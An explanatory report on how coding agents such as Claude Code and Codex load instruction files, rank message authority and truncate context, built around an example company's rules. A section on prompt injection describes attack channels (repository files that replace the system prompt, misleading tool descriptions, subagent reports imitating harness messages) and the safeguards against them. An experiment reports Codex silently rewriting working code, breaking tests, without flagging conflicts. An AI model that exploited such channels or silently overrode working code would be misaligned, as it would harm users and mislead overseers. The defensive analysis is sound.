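# How instructions enter an AI agent's context, and what that means for controlling the agent

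## How an agent's context is put together

An AI agent is a large language model joined to software that lets it act. The model can only take in text and produce text. The software, called the harness, reads the model's output and carries out any requested action, such as opening a file or running a command. It then returns the result so that the model can continue. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents for writing software, and both companies have published detailed accounts of how these agents work.

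People who deploy an agent usually write the rules they want it to follow in ordinary prose. A rule can influence the model only if the harness includes it in the agent's context, which is the text the model receives. If the harness leaves a rule out, the agent carries on with its task, often with no error message.

In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a 2026 report for the United Nations University, Liu distinguishes the harness from two things people confuse with it, the environment and the platform. The environment is what the agent acts on, such as files, browsers and databases. The platform is the commercial or institutional channel through which a customer gets the agent. The harness assembles the text for each call to the model, so two products that run the same model can give it quite different rules.

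### Nothing carries over between calls

Developers reach a commercial model through an API, an interface that accepts a request over the network and returns the model's output. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, as it stood in December 2026, describes the interface to the Claude models as stateless by default, so the calling program sends the full conversation history with every request. That history can include earlier replies that the developer wrote in Claude's name, and the model continues from there.

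Some services can store the conversation so that later requests carry only the new messages. Anthropic has a test feature that does this on its own servers, but a stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request. The sender transmits less data, but the model still processes the whole conversation each time. As of January 2026, Codex did not use OpenAI's equivalent. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that OpenAI wanted each request to stand alone, partly for customers who do not allow it to retain their data.

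If a developer tells an agent on Monday to leave the production database alone, that instruction is only part of Monday's conversation. Tuesday's session starts with a fresh context, which won't include the instruction unless someone saved it where the harness will load it. Claude Code can save some corrections itself as notes for later sessions, but the model chooses what to save.

The context also has a maximum size, called the context window. Vendors measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text (often a word or part of one) that a model processes. Both the input and the output of a call count towards the limit. By November 2026, Anthropic offered a window of one million tokens on most of its recent models. That can hold several long books, but an agent that reads files and runs commands for hours can still fill it.

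### A company with three rules

Suppose a company keeps all its code in one repository, a shared folder with a recorded history of every change. One subfolder, services/payments, holds the code that charges and refunds customers. The company has written down three rules for any agent that works there:

1. Never run a migration against the production database. (A migration is a script that changes the structure of a database, and a bad one can destroy live data.)
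2. Store money as integer cents, so that $19.99 becomes 1999. This applies to the payments code only, and it avoids the rounding errors that decimal fractions cause.
3. Never send customer data outside the company.

The migration rule forbids a fairly recognisable command. The cents rule concerns how code looks in one folder. The customer-data rule depends on what a piece of text means and where it is going, and an agent can send text in many ways.

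### One task, call by call

A developer at this company opens Codex and types, "Add partial refunds to the payments service." The steps below are the sequence Bolin describes for January 2026, applied to that request.

1. The prompt begins with a system message, whose content OpenAI's server supplies. Next come the tool definitions, each giving a tool's name, what it does and the parameters it takes. One of them describes a shell tool, which runs commands on the developer's machine. After these comes a set of base instructions, which Codex normally selects to suit the model. Text of this sort, which the maker or operator of an agent places first, is generally known as the system prompt.
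2. Codex then inserts several messages that the developer never typed. One describes the sandbox, the limits on which files and networks the shell tool can reach. Another can hold extra instructions from the developer's configuration file. Another gathers standing guidance from several sources, with the more specific guidance later; the company's rules arrive here, if they arrive at all. A short note gives the current folder and the type of shell.
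3. The developer's sentence goes at the end, and Codex sends the whole list to the model.
4. The model's output is a request to call the shell tool with a command that prints one of the payments files. At this point nothing has happened on the machine. Codex runs the command and collects the output.
5. Codex appends the request and the output to everything it sent before, and calls the model again. The old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. OpenAI designed it that way because its servers can then reuse earlier computation.
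6. The cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the developer and no tool call.

Claude Code runs much the same loop. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, as of September 2026, gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one and runs the tests again, then reports success. This takes four passes through the loop, and the harness sends the system prompt and the tool definitions each time.

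The user's own words, like any short rule, are a tiny share of the context. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulated Claude Code session from May 2026, gives representative sizes: 4,200 tokens for the system prompt, 1,800 for the project's instruction file, and 450 for descriptions of skills. Smaller items bring the total to 7,850 before the user types anything. The user's request adds 45 tokens, and one source file that the model then opens adds 2,400.

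Each message in the list has a role, a label that indicates how much weight the model should give it. Codex's roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. The assistant role marks the model's own earlier output. Codex sends tool results as a separate type of item, Anthropic's software returns them inside a user message, and some other interfaces have a "tool" role for them.

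A message's role label doesn't reliably show who wrote the text. Codex puts its standing guidance under the user role. According to Anthropic's glossary of November 2026, Claude Code also delivers the project's instruction file in a user message or, on some models, in a system message separate from the system prompt. A company's rules can therefore reach the model under the same label as a developer's passing request.

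### What the harness adds and removes along the way

An instruction file is a text file of standing guidance that a harness loads for the model. The two common names are AGENTS.md, which most coding agents accept, and CLAUDE.md, which is Claude Code's own. Some of these files load when the session starts, and others load when the agent accesses a file in a certain folder.

A skill packages instructions for a particular job, such as releasing a new version of a product. The harness normally loads only a short description of the skill and adds the full text when the model or the user invokes it. This keeps the context small, but any rules inside the skill are missing from the context until then.

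Agents can also start other agents, called subagents, to do part of the work. A subagent usually works in a fresh context and returns a summary to the parent agent that started it. A fresh context does not contain the earlier conversation, so a rule the user gave only in that conversation does not reach the subagent unless the parent agent repeats it in the task description.

When a session nears the limit of the context window, the harness replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary (compaction). The summary may omit instructions from those parts.

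A hook is a program that the harness runs at a fixed event, such as before every tool call, regardless of what the model decides. Unlike instructions in the context, it can take effect without the model reading anything. A hook can add text to the context. It can also block a tool call, in which case the command never runs and the model receives a rejection message instead of a result.

### How many instruction files there are

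Instruction files were a niche practice in the summer of 2025. In *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, Sharma (2026) counted them using the search engine of GitHub, the largest host of public code. In November 2026, the search returned 1.4 million AGENTS.md files and 1.1 million CLAUDE.md files, excluding copied and archived repositories. In August 2025, there were about 20,000 AGENTS.md files. That earlier figure is rounded and comes from archived copies of the AGENTS.md website, so the 70-fold growth is approximate, though no plausible correction would make it small. The count also excludes private repositories, where most companies presumably keep their rules.

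These are counts of files, not projects. About 719,000 of the AGENTS.md files, roughly half, sit at the top of a repository, where there can be only one. The rest sit in subfolders, such as services/payments, and a harness may load those at a different time or not at all. Agents are also writing more of the text in instruction files. Sharma examined the 52 projects among GitHub's 100 most-starred that had such files. Excluding one very prolific project, Sharma found that the share of edits to these files with declared AI authorship rose from 6% in the last quarter of 2025 to 22% in October and November 2026.

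For *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 repositories. The files were typically short, with a median length between about 335 and 535 words depending on the agent. They tended to grow, because developers added text far more often than they removed it. In a hand-labelled sample of 332 files, 75.9% covered testing and only 14.8% covered security. Most files in the sample contain instructions for doing the work, and few include things the agent must not do. The example company is therefore somewhat unusual in having a written rule about customer data.

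### Loaded, obeyed, or stopped anyway

Suppose that, a week later, somebody finds a refund stored as 19.99 in the payments code. The agent may have ignored the rule, or the rule may never have been in its context. To explain the error, somebody has to check separately whether the rule was loaded, whether the agent obeyed it, and whether anything would have stopped the action anyway.

Whether an instruction is loaded depends on the harness. If the company wrote the cents rule in a CLAUDE.md inside services/payments, then Claude Code, as Anthropic documented it in November 2026, loads that file only when the agent reads, writes or edits another file in the same subfolder. An agent that designs the refund feature from the top of the repository, without opening any payments code, works without the rule. Claude Code has a command that lists the instruction files loaded at launch, and it prints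 a line when it loads another, so users can usually determine whether the rule was loaded.

Adherence is how often an agent obeys a rule that is in its context. Anthropic says of instruction files that "there's no guarantee of strict compliance", and agents follow vague or conflicting instructions least reliably. Compliance with a rule is only weak evidence that the rule was loaded. An agent that never received a rule to store money as cents may still do so because the surrounding code does, then get it wrong in the first new file where there is no pattern to copy.

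Enforcement happens outside the model. For example, the production database may reject the agent's password, or a hook may inspect each command and block any that would run a migration there. Either one protects the live data even if the rule never reached the context and the model requested the migration. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) says that an instruction is the wrong tool for a "never do this" rule, because the model will follow it most of the time but can fail in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains hostile instructions. This admission deserves some weight because Anthropic sells the model and has an incentive to praise its obedience.

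Permissions can enforce some of the company's rules better than others. Blocking a migration is feasible. Protecting customer data is harder, because it can leave through a web request, an email or a commit to a public repository, and blocking one route leaves the others open. In January 2026, for example, Codex's sandbox covered its own shell tool but not the tools that outside programs supplied to it. Permissions can't enforce the cents rule, because the agent is allowed to edit the file, and only a test or a reviewer would catch that it wrote the wrong kind of number.

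A coverage gap exists where a rule should apply but is neither in the context nor enforced outside it. A gap produces the same bad line of code as an agent ignoring a rule in its context, but the two need different repairs. Rewriting the rule in capital letters won't prevent another stray 19.99 if the file containing the rule never loaded.

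## Listing the channels instructions come through and the weight each carries

The company with three rules could write them in a shared instruction file, have an administrator install them on every machine, or pass them to the agent at launch. Each of these is an instruction channel, a route by which text that can direct the agent enters its context. Other channels are open to outsiders, such as the author of a web page the agent reads. Model makers therefore train models to give some messages more weight than others.

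### How model makers rank messages

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, including what they should do when instructions conflict. It sorts instructions into levels, and a higher level overrides a lower one:

1. Root: rules in the Model Spec that no message can override.
2. System: rules that OpenAI sets in the Model Spec or in system messages. Only OpenAI can write these.
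3. Developer: instructions from whoever builds an application on OpenAI's models.
4. User: instructions from the person using the application.
5. Guideline: defaults that the situation alone can override. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the default against swearing.
6. No authority: tool output, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted text inside any message.

To decide which instructions apply, the model should gather candidates from the Model Spec and from ordinary, unquoted text in system, developer and user messages. Each candidate takes the authority level of the message it came in. The model should then discard any candidate that conflicts with a higher-level instruction or a later message at the same level, or that looks like a mistake.

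This affects where the company should put its migration rule. In Codex, a rule in AGENTS.md has only user-level authority, so if the developer later types "run the migration on production", the newer message takes precedence. The model may still ask for confirmation, because OpenAI also wants it to be careful with irreversible actions. A rule in a developer message would outrank the typed request.

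Tool output has no authority by default, but a user can give it some. When someone asks a coding agent to build a feature, OpenAI expects the model to follow AGENTS and README files and relevant code comments, even if it found them by opening files. The model should ignore other instructions in tool output if they are unrelated to the task, follow them if they are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask about them if they could have serious side effects. It should also consider where instructions come from, trusting an AGENTS.md in the current folder more than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page not at all.

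These details come from the October 2025 text. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe revisions in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to the authority levels in either.

OpenAI trains its models to follow these levels by giving them tasks in which instructions of different rank conflict. It found that this training made models more responsive to safety rules in system prompts and better at resisting malicious instructions in tool output. The Model Spec says that production models do not yet fully match it.

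As of November 2026, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes instruction files and the agent's own notes as context, not enforced configuration. If a user's personal rule conflicts with a project rule, Claude may follow either one. The project rule comes later in the context, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the later rule takes precedence.

### Ten channels

The last column of this table uses OpenAI's levels, except where it mentions Claude Code. The Claude Code details date from late 2026, and the Codex details from January to October 2026.

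| Channel | Who can write to it | Role it arrives in | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's system prompt | The company that makes the agent | System prompt (Claude Code); system message and base instructions (Codex) | System or developer |
| Text the operator appends | Whoever launches or configures the agent | System prompt (Claude Code); developer message (Codex) | Developer |
| Organization-managed instructions | Administrators of the company's machines | Same as other CLAUDE.md files (Claude Code) | User, going by the role; guidance only in Claude Code |
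| User and project instruction files | The user, for personal files; anyone whose changes enter the repository, for project files | User message; a separate system message on some Claude models | User; guidance only in Claude Code |
| Memory the agent writes | The agent; the user can edit it | A message at the start of the session (Claude Code); the system prompt, for a subagent's own notes | Same standing as instruction files in Claude Code |
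| Tool definitions | The agent's maker, for built-in tools; outside developers, for the rest | System or developer message | System or developer |
| Skills | Users, contributors to the repository, administrators, outside developers | The harness decides; tool output if the model opens the file itself | That of the role |
| Hook output | The hook's author, and the authors of any text the hook passes on | The harness decides; a message blocking a tool call replaces the tool's result | That of the role |
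| Subagent reports | The subagent and, indirectly, the authors of whatever it read | Tool result or completion notice | None |
| Files and web pages read through tools | Anyone who can edit the file or page | Tool result | None, unless the user's request lends it some |

The same text can have different authority depending on how it arrives. When Codex inserts an AGENTS.md at the start of a session, the file has user-level authority. If the model then uses a shell command to open another AGENTS.md in a subfolder, that text is tool output, and its authority depends on what the user seems to want.

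Anthropic lets administrators install an organization-managed CLAUDE.md on every machine, and developers can't exclude it with the setting that excludes other instruction files. It still has no higher rank than the user and project files, which load after it as text of the same kind. A session started with CLAUDE.md loading turned off doesn't receive it at all. Anthropic advises administrators to use the file for guidance and to put anything that needs enforcement in managed settings, which the harness applies whatever the model does.

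### The harness's maker chooses the placement

Anthropic and OpenAI both deliver instruction files as user messages, but both also offer a higher-ranking place for other text. Anthropic's --append-system-prompt option adds instructions at the system prompt level. Because someone has to pass it at launch, it suits scripts and automation better than interactive use. In OpenAI's Codex, extra instructions in the configuration file arrive as a developer message. The company could give its migration rule more weight in either product, but it would have to maintain the rule outside the repository, where code reviewers won't see it.

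Wording can also add weight. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reproduces the preamble that Claude Code places before instruction files. It says that the instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior" and that the model must follow them exactly. Codex adds no such preamble. It gives AGENTS.md a heading with the project's path and wraps the content in an INSTRUCTIONS tag.

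That tag fits poorly with the Model Spec, which treats text inside XML tags like this one as quoted material with no authority. Taken literally, that rule would give a company's AGENTS.md no authority. In practice, Codex treats the file's contents as instructions and follows them very closely.

Accounts differ on how Codex arranges AGENTS.md files in the context. *IH-Benchmark and the Instruction Hierarchy Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) describes each file arriving as a separate user message, while Xu and Wu describe the personal and project files sharing one message. In both accounts, the files arrive in the user role.

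### Where most of Claude Code's system prompt went

Makers also move guidance between channels as their models improve. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measured loss on its coding evaluations.

Anthropic moved some of the guidance to channels that load on demand. It turned the old prompt's detailed instructions for reviewing and verifying code into skills. Instructions for using tools went into the tool descriptions. Earlier, these instructions had often appeared in both the prompt and the tool descriptions, because older models sometimes needed the repetition.

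Anthropic replaced other rules with an instruction that relies on the model's judgment. Under the old prompt, the model was to write no comments by default, keep any comment to one short line, and create no planning documents unless the user asked for them. Under the new prompt, it is to write code that reads like the surrounding code, matching its comment density, naming and idiom. Anthropic had found the old rules wrong for some requests, such as work on very complex code that needs longer comments. The rules also conflicted with instructions from other channels. In transcripts of its own staff's sessions, Anthropic found single requests that contained instructions both to leave documentation as appropriate and to add no comments. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but needed more reasoning to do so.

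Anthropic wrote some of the old rules to prevent rare disasters such as deleted files, and a coding evaluation may not detect a small increase in those. The maker's system prompt can change a great deal between versions, so a company that depends on a default in that prompt should also write the rule in a channel it controls.

### An experiment with outdated instruction files

A written rule can outlive the practice it describes. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after the first commit. They also found outdated rules in well-maintained projects. For example, a skill file for agents still listed version 18 of React, a library for building interfaces, for 13 days after the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19.

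An October 2026 study tested what agents do when the instruction file and the existing code disagree. It used 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature that didn't mention conventions. To add the feature, the agent had to make four or five choices between two conventions, such as reporting progress with Python's print function or with its logging system. The existing code consistently used one convention and the instruction file asked for the other. Each of the 16 kinds of choice appeared in both directions across the projects, so an agent's general preference for logging, for example, would not favour either the file or the code.

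Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex ran GPT-6 Sol. Each agent did every project four times, twice with an extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs. The sentence told the agent to follow the existing code wherever documentation and code disagreed, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. A script classified the choices in the new code, and another model, which wasn't told whether the run included the extra sentence, checked whether each reply mentioned a conflict.

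| Measure | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code, both agents | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Choices that followed the code, Claude Code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Choices that followed the code, Codex | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Codex runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs in which all tests passed, both agents | 89.4% | 100% |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of choices followed the outdated file. The remainder matched neither convention or followed the code.

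The two agents reached that result differently. Claude Code named the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs without the sentence, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. One reply listed the existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. A developer who read the reply would at least learn about the conflict.

Codex pointed out the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 60 it followed the file without comment, and in the other 20 it rewrote working code to match the file. The rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. When Xu and Wu restored the projects' original tests, those tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one project, AGENTS.md specified plain text constants, but the code used an enumeration, a fixed list of named values. Codex replaced the enumeration, so the original tests could no longer find it.

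For the company's cents rule, the breakdown by kind of choice matters more than the average. Both agents usually followed the file in 14 of the 16 kinds. The exceptions were money and configuration, where Claude Code followed the outdated file less than half the time. Xu and Wu report the money result for both directions together, so it doesn't show how often an agent would follow a cents rule over older code that stores decimals. Still, the result suggests that loading the rule may not be enough to make the agent follow it.

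### Does the channel's rank explain the result?

Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour mainly to the file outranking the code. The harness delivers the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, and models are trained to put instructions first. From this, Xu and Wu correctly predicted that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that an instruction favouring the code would reverse the outcome.

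However, the experiment never varied the channel. In all 320 runs, the instruction file arrived in a user message and the code arrived through a tool. The added sentence changed what the instructions asked for, so we would expect it to work under almost any theory in which agents obey explicit instructions.

The file's wording alone could produce the same result, whatever the file's rank. "Use print() for progress messages" is a command, while a line of code that writes to a log is only an example of what somebody once did. Xu and Wu count the imperative wording as one of the causes. An agent might obey that command wherever it found it, including in a document it opened through a tool.

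The agents may also have made a reasonable guess about what the team wanted, since in many real projects the written standard is newer than the code and the older modules have yet to be converted. Claude Code's remark that the modules go against CLAUDE.md fits this explanation, and so do Codex's rewrites. Order could matter too, since an agent receives the instruction file before it opens any code and may base its plan on that file.

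Xu and Wu rule out one alternative explanation, that the effect requires Claude Code's emphatic preamble. Codex has no such preamble and still followed the file in 93.9% of its choices.

Rank explains some of the evidence poorly. The file and the code had the same ranks in every kind of choice, yet Claude Code treated choices about money and configuration differently from the rest. Xu and Wu also cite a study in which coding agents followed rules in project files over rules in tool descriptions, and they take this as another case of the same ordering. But OpenAI places tool documentation in system or developer messages, which rank above user messages, so if rank decided the matter, the agents should have followed the tool descriptions.

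The added sentence is another awkward case. It had the same rank as the project file and came earlier in the same message, so neither rank nor a preference for later instructions explains why it prevailed. Xu and Wu say it prevailed because it addressed this exact kind of conflict, which is plausible, but that explanation relies on the sentence's content rather than its rank or position.

Claude Code's shortened system prompt may be another counterexample. It includes an instruction to match the naming and idiom of the surrounding code, which is close to the one Xu and Wu added. If the version they tested contained that line, the model followed a user-level file over a system-level instruction in most of the choices the instruction covered. They don't reproduce the system prompt, so this is a conjecture.

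A direct test would put the same line, such as the rule about print, in the system prompt, in an instruction file and in a document that the agent opens through a tool. If rank is the cause, the agent should follow the line less often in each successive channel. A second test, of whether the agent is guessing at the team's intentions, would give it commit dates showing that the file is out of date. Rank probably has some effect, since OpenAI deliberately trains for it. Xu and Wu have shown only that the agent usually follows an explicit instruction over a pattern in the code, and that a more pointed instruction can reverse this.

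Their remedy also carries a risk for the company. In every project they built, Xu and Wu assumed the file was outdated, and the sentence is an instruction to follow the code. Suppose the payments code still contains old decimal amounts and the cents rule is a new policy. A developer with the sentence in a personal instruction file will then tend to get more decimals, and colleagues may not know why. The request to report inconsistencies is safer to adopt. Both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs with the sentence, and a person can then decide which source is wrong. The company could also give code precedence only in matters of style and name the rules the agent should always follow, though Xu and Wu didn't test such a version.

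### Unwanted writers and the safeguards against them

Prompt injection means placing instructions in outside content to make a model do something the user did not ask for. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people through plausible stories. A filter that looks for known malicious phrases will therefore miss some of them. Ranking tool output last is one defence, but it doesn't help when the injected text arrives through a higher-ranked channel.

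Instruction files in a repository are one channel. When a developer downloads an unfamiliar project and starts an agent in it, the agent may receive those files in the same message role as the developer's own messages. In Claude Code, a repository can also replace the default system prompt, because a whole session can run as a custom agent with its own prompt. A settings file in the project can make that agent the default for every session there, and the agent's definition can be in the same repository. Anyone who can change those two files can therefore write the system prompt, which is the highest-ranking channel in Claude Code.

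Several safeguards in Claude Code rely on a person to vouch for the source of instructions. A CLAUDE.md file can import other files, and when a project's CLAUDE.md imports files from outside the working folder, Claude Code lists them in a dialog and waits for approval. If the user declines, the imports stay disabled and the dialog doesn't return. Anthropic added the dialog because other people can commit files to a shared project. In most sessions, imports in the user's personal CLAUDE.md load without the dialog.

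Claude Code checks programs more strictly than text. A project's agent files can define hooks and MCP servers, which are outside programs that supply tools through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol. Claude Code skips both until the user has trusted the folder the agent file came from (before version 2.1.238, it loaded these MCP servers without checking trust). Claude Code also ignores hooks, MCP servers and permission modes in subagents that come with a plugin, an add-on package from another developer. These checks cover where a file came from and whether its programs may run, but not the instructions in a repository's own CLAUDE.md, so someone needs to read that file before trusting the folder.

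Tool descriptions have a similar weakness. The developer of an outside tool writes its description, and the harness adds it to the definitions the model uses to choose tools. A misleading description could lead the agent to choose the wrong tool or share more data than the job requires, which could break the company's customer-data rule. OpenAI recommends that developers give the model enough information about each tool to judge whether to trust it. In Claude Code, administrators can restrict which MCP servers may connect, including servers that a subagent defines.

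A subagent's report can contain text that no person has reviewed, because subagents read files, web pages and command output. As of late 2026, Claude Code scans each final report before the parent agent reads it. If a report imitates the harness's messages, the scan inserts a backslash so that the imitation reads as ordinary text. The scan also adds a warning line when a report imitates certain harness tags or mentions settings that bypass permission checks. Anthropic says the scan removes nothing and doesn't judge whether content is malicious. The report arrives under a label stating that instructions and claims of approval inside it don't carry the user's authority. If the parent agent calls a tool because of something in the report, the call still has to pass the session's permission checks.

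A subagent treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal directions for its task, so these carry more weight than messages the subagent sends back. But no message from any agent counts as the user's approval of a pending permission request, and no such message can change a subagent's permission settings or its CLAUDE.md.

Agents now write a noticeable share of instruction files. In the 52 popular projects that Sharma examined, 393 of the 2,573 commits to these files (15.3%) were declared as AI-written, and 33 of the projects had at least one. The true share is probably higher, because Sharma could count only commits that declared AI help. However, a single project accounts for 101 of the 393. Claude is credited with 196 of the other 292, partly because Claude Code adds a co-author line by default and some other tools don't.

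A human may have carefully reviewed a declared AI commit, so the figure doesn't measure unwanted text, but it does show how text can gain authority between sessions. The Model Spec gives no authority to a model's own earlier messages or to the web pages and files it read. If the agent writes a conclusion from that material into AGENTS.md, Codex delivers it as a user message in the next session. The agent could then treat a mistaken inference about how the payments code stores money as a rule.

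The company can catch this in a repository by requiring a person to approve every change to an instruction file. Claude Code's ordinary memory notes need a separate check because they stay on one machine, outside version control. A user can read or edit them with the /memory command. A subagent's notes can have project scope, which Anthropic recommends as the default because it lets a team share them through version control. Claude Code loads the start of those notes into the subagent's system prompt, so a reviewer should read changes to them as closely as changes to AGENTS.md.

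## Working out which instruction files load at the start

When a session starts, the harness searches certain folders for instruction files with certain names and puts what it finds into the context. The search depends on the working directory, the folder where the developer starts the agent. Two people with identical copies of a repository can therefore give their agents different rules by starting them in different folders.

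Suppose the company has written its rules in AGENTS.md files because its developers use several different brands of agent. The file at the top of the repository contains the migration rule and the customer-data rule, and services/payments/AGENTS.md contains the cents rule. The repository has no CLAUDE.md.

### How Claude Code searches

These steps follow the documentation that Anthropic had published by November 2026. A tilde (~) stands for the user's home folder.

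1. Load the organization-managed CLAUDE.md, if administrators have installed one.
2. Load the user's personal instructions from ~/.claude/CLAUDE.md and the folder ~/.claude/rules/.
3. Look in the working directory and every folder above it for CLAUDE.md, .claude/CLAUDE.md and CLAUDE.local.md. CLAUDE.local.md is for private notes that a developer keeps out of the shared repository.
4. If step 3 finds nothing, look in the same folders for AGENTS.md and .claude/AGENTS.md. The managed and personal files from steps 1 and 2 don't affect this check.
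5. Load the project's rules files from .claude/rules/, except those that name the paths they apply to. Those load later, when the agent opens a matching file.
6. Skip any file that matches a pattern in the claudeMdExcludes setting, and any file over 4 MiB.
7. Where a file contains an import, written as @ followed by a path, load the imported file too. Imported files can import others, up to four levels deep.
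8. Join the project's files in order, from the top of the disk down to the working directory. Within each folder, CLAUDE.local.md comes after CLAUDE.md.

The search continues into the directories above the repository, so a CLAUDE.md in ~/code loads in every project under ~/code. Because of step 4, that file also stops Claude Code from reading those projects' AGENTS.md files.

Step 4 dates from version 2.1.277, released in September 2026, so older pages that say Claude Code never reads AGENTS.md are out of date. They include the *AI harness engineering compatibility matrix* (2026), a third-party comparison of ten coding tools that was correct when last updated in May. Under the documented rule, a single CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md anywhere in or above the working directory switches AGENTS.md off. Newer summaries can mislead readers about this rule. *I don't want AGENTS.md* (Sarajčić, 2026)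 quotes Anthropic's announcement that Claude will use AGENTS.md "if there is no CLAUDE.md in a folder", which sounds like a separate check for each folder. *How to write an AGENTS.md that coding agents actually follow* (van der Lee, 2026) says that CLAUDE.md takes the place of AGENTS.md but doesn't mention CLAUDE.local.md.

### How Codex searches

OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, as it stood in May 2026, gives this procedure:

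1. In the Codex home folder, normally ~/.codex, load AGENTS.override.md if it exists and AGENTS.md otherwise. Codex uses only the first non-empty file here.
2. Find the project root, which is usually the top of the Git repository. If there isn't one, search only the working directory.
3. Walk down from the project root to the working directory. In each folder, look for AGENTS.override.md, then AGENTS.md, then any fallback names listed in Codex's configuration, and take at most one file.
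4. Join the files in that order with blank lines between them, leaving out empty ones.
5. Stop adding text when the combined size reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default.

Once per run, Codex works out which instruction files to load. It ignores folders above the project root, so a stray file in ~/code has no effect. It also ignores folders below the working directory. OpenAI's page describes no import syntax and no way to exclude a single file.

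### One repository, two starting folders

Suppose one of the company's developers adds a CLAUDE.local.md at the top of the repository, with a private instruction to keep commit messages short. The table shows which of the company's rules are in the context when the session starts.

| Started from | CLAUDE.local.md at the top? | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the repository | No | Migration, customer data | Migration, customer data |
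| Top of the repository | Yes | None | Migration, customer data |
| services/payments | No | All three | All three |
| services/payments | Yes | None | All three |

If a developer starts either agent at the top of the repository and asks for partial refunds, the agent begins without the cents rule. Claude Code adds the payments instruction file later, when it opens a file in that folder with its Read tool. Codex has already finished searching for instruction files, so the cents rule enters its context only if the model opens the payments AGENTS.md itself.

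The private note stops Claude Code from loading any of the three rules for this developer. The payments file won't load later either, because Claude Code reads AGENTS.md in subfolders only when the check in step 4 found no other file. Git doesn't record the note, so colleagues can't see why this developer's agent behaves differently. In an interactive session, Claude Code normally prints a line saying that it found no CLAUDE.md and loaded AGENTS.md. To spot the problem, the developer would have to notice that this line is missing.

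If the note is in services/payments instead, an agent started at the top receives the root AGENTS.md as usual but never the payments one, because that folder now has its own CLAUDE.local.md. An agent started in services/payments receives neither AGENTS.md.

The company could have named its files CLAUDE.md instead. Claude Code would then load them whether or not there was a private note, but Codex would load them only if its configuration listed CLAUDE.md as a fallback name.

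### Repairing the CLAUDE.local.md gap

Claude Code reads both CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md files when its Project instructions setting has the value `claude-md-and-agents-md`. It accepts this setting from the user's own settings, a settings file passed at launch and managed settings, but ignores it in a project's settings files. Administrators can therefore set this value on every machine they manage, but the maintainers of an open-source project can't set it for their contributors.

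The company can commit a CLAUDE.md that contains only the line @AGENTS.md. Claude Code then imports the shared rules and loads a private CLAUDE.local.md alongside them. But the new CLAUDE.md also counts in step 4. If the company adds one only at the top of the repository, Claude Code stops reading services/payments/AGENTS.md, and the cents rule no longer loads for anyone. To prevent this, each AGENTS.md needs a CLAUDE.md next to it that imports it.

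Imports can also be a problem for agents started in a subfolder, because imports from outside the working directory trigger an approval dialog. Read literally, that rule includes the root AGENTS.md whenever a developer starts the agent in services/payments. If the developer declines, the agent would not get the migration and customer-data rules.

The import also has to be in the right form. Claude Code doesn't import a path in quotation marks or backticks, although backticks are the usual way to write a file name in Markdown. It also ends a path at the first space unless a backslash comes before the space. If the CLAUDE.md instead tells the model in words to read AGENTS.md, the rules enter the context only if the model opens the file.

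A symbolic link, a file that redirects to another file, also works on most systems. Anthropic warns that on Windows, Git by default turns a committed link into an ordinary text file. A developer on Windows then gets a one-line CLAUDE.md instead of the rules.

### When the root file uses up the space

Codex's 32 KiB limit applies to the project's files together, and the root file comes first. Suppose the company's root AGENTS.md has grown to 30 KiB and its payments file is 5 KiB. For an agent started in services/payments, the sums are:

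| | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Limit (32 KiB) | 32,768 |
| Root file (30 KiB) | 30,720 |
| Space left for the payments file | 2,048 |
| Payments file (5 KiB) | 5,120 |
| Excess | 3,072 |

Codex's source code shows that it cuts the payments file at the limit rather than dropping the whole file, though OpenAI's statement that Codex "stops adding files" could mean either. In *read all AGENTS.md up to git root (#2532)*, a change to Codex from August 2025, the program reads each file only up to the number of bytes left under the limit. The agent receives the first 2,048 bytes of the payments file, about 350 words, and loses the other 60%. The cut can fall in the middle of a sentence, and Codex doesn't open any files after that one. OpenAI's page of May 2026 also refers to truncation, so this behaviour had probably not changed by then.

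If Codex started from the nearest file, it would cut the same 3 KiB from the root file and load the payments rules in full. Its actual order risks cutting the most specific rules, which are often the ones an agent is least able to guess.

Users get little warning when Codex cuts or skips a file. The August 2025 code logs a message when it cuts a file, but *The AGENTS.md Bloat Problem* (2026) reports that nothing appears on screen. It also reports that Codex logs nothing, which the source code contradicts, at least for August 2025. If the root file is exactly 32 KiB, the code skips the payments file without logging a message, because no single file exceeded the space available. The same change to Codex added a list of AGENTS.md files to its status screen. Codex builds that list before it applies the limit, so the list can include a file that it cut or never opened.

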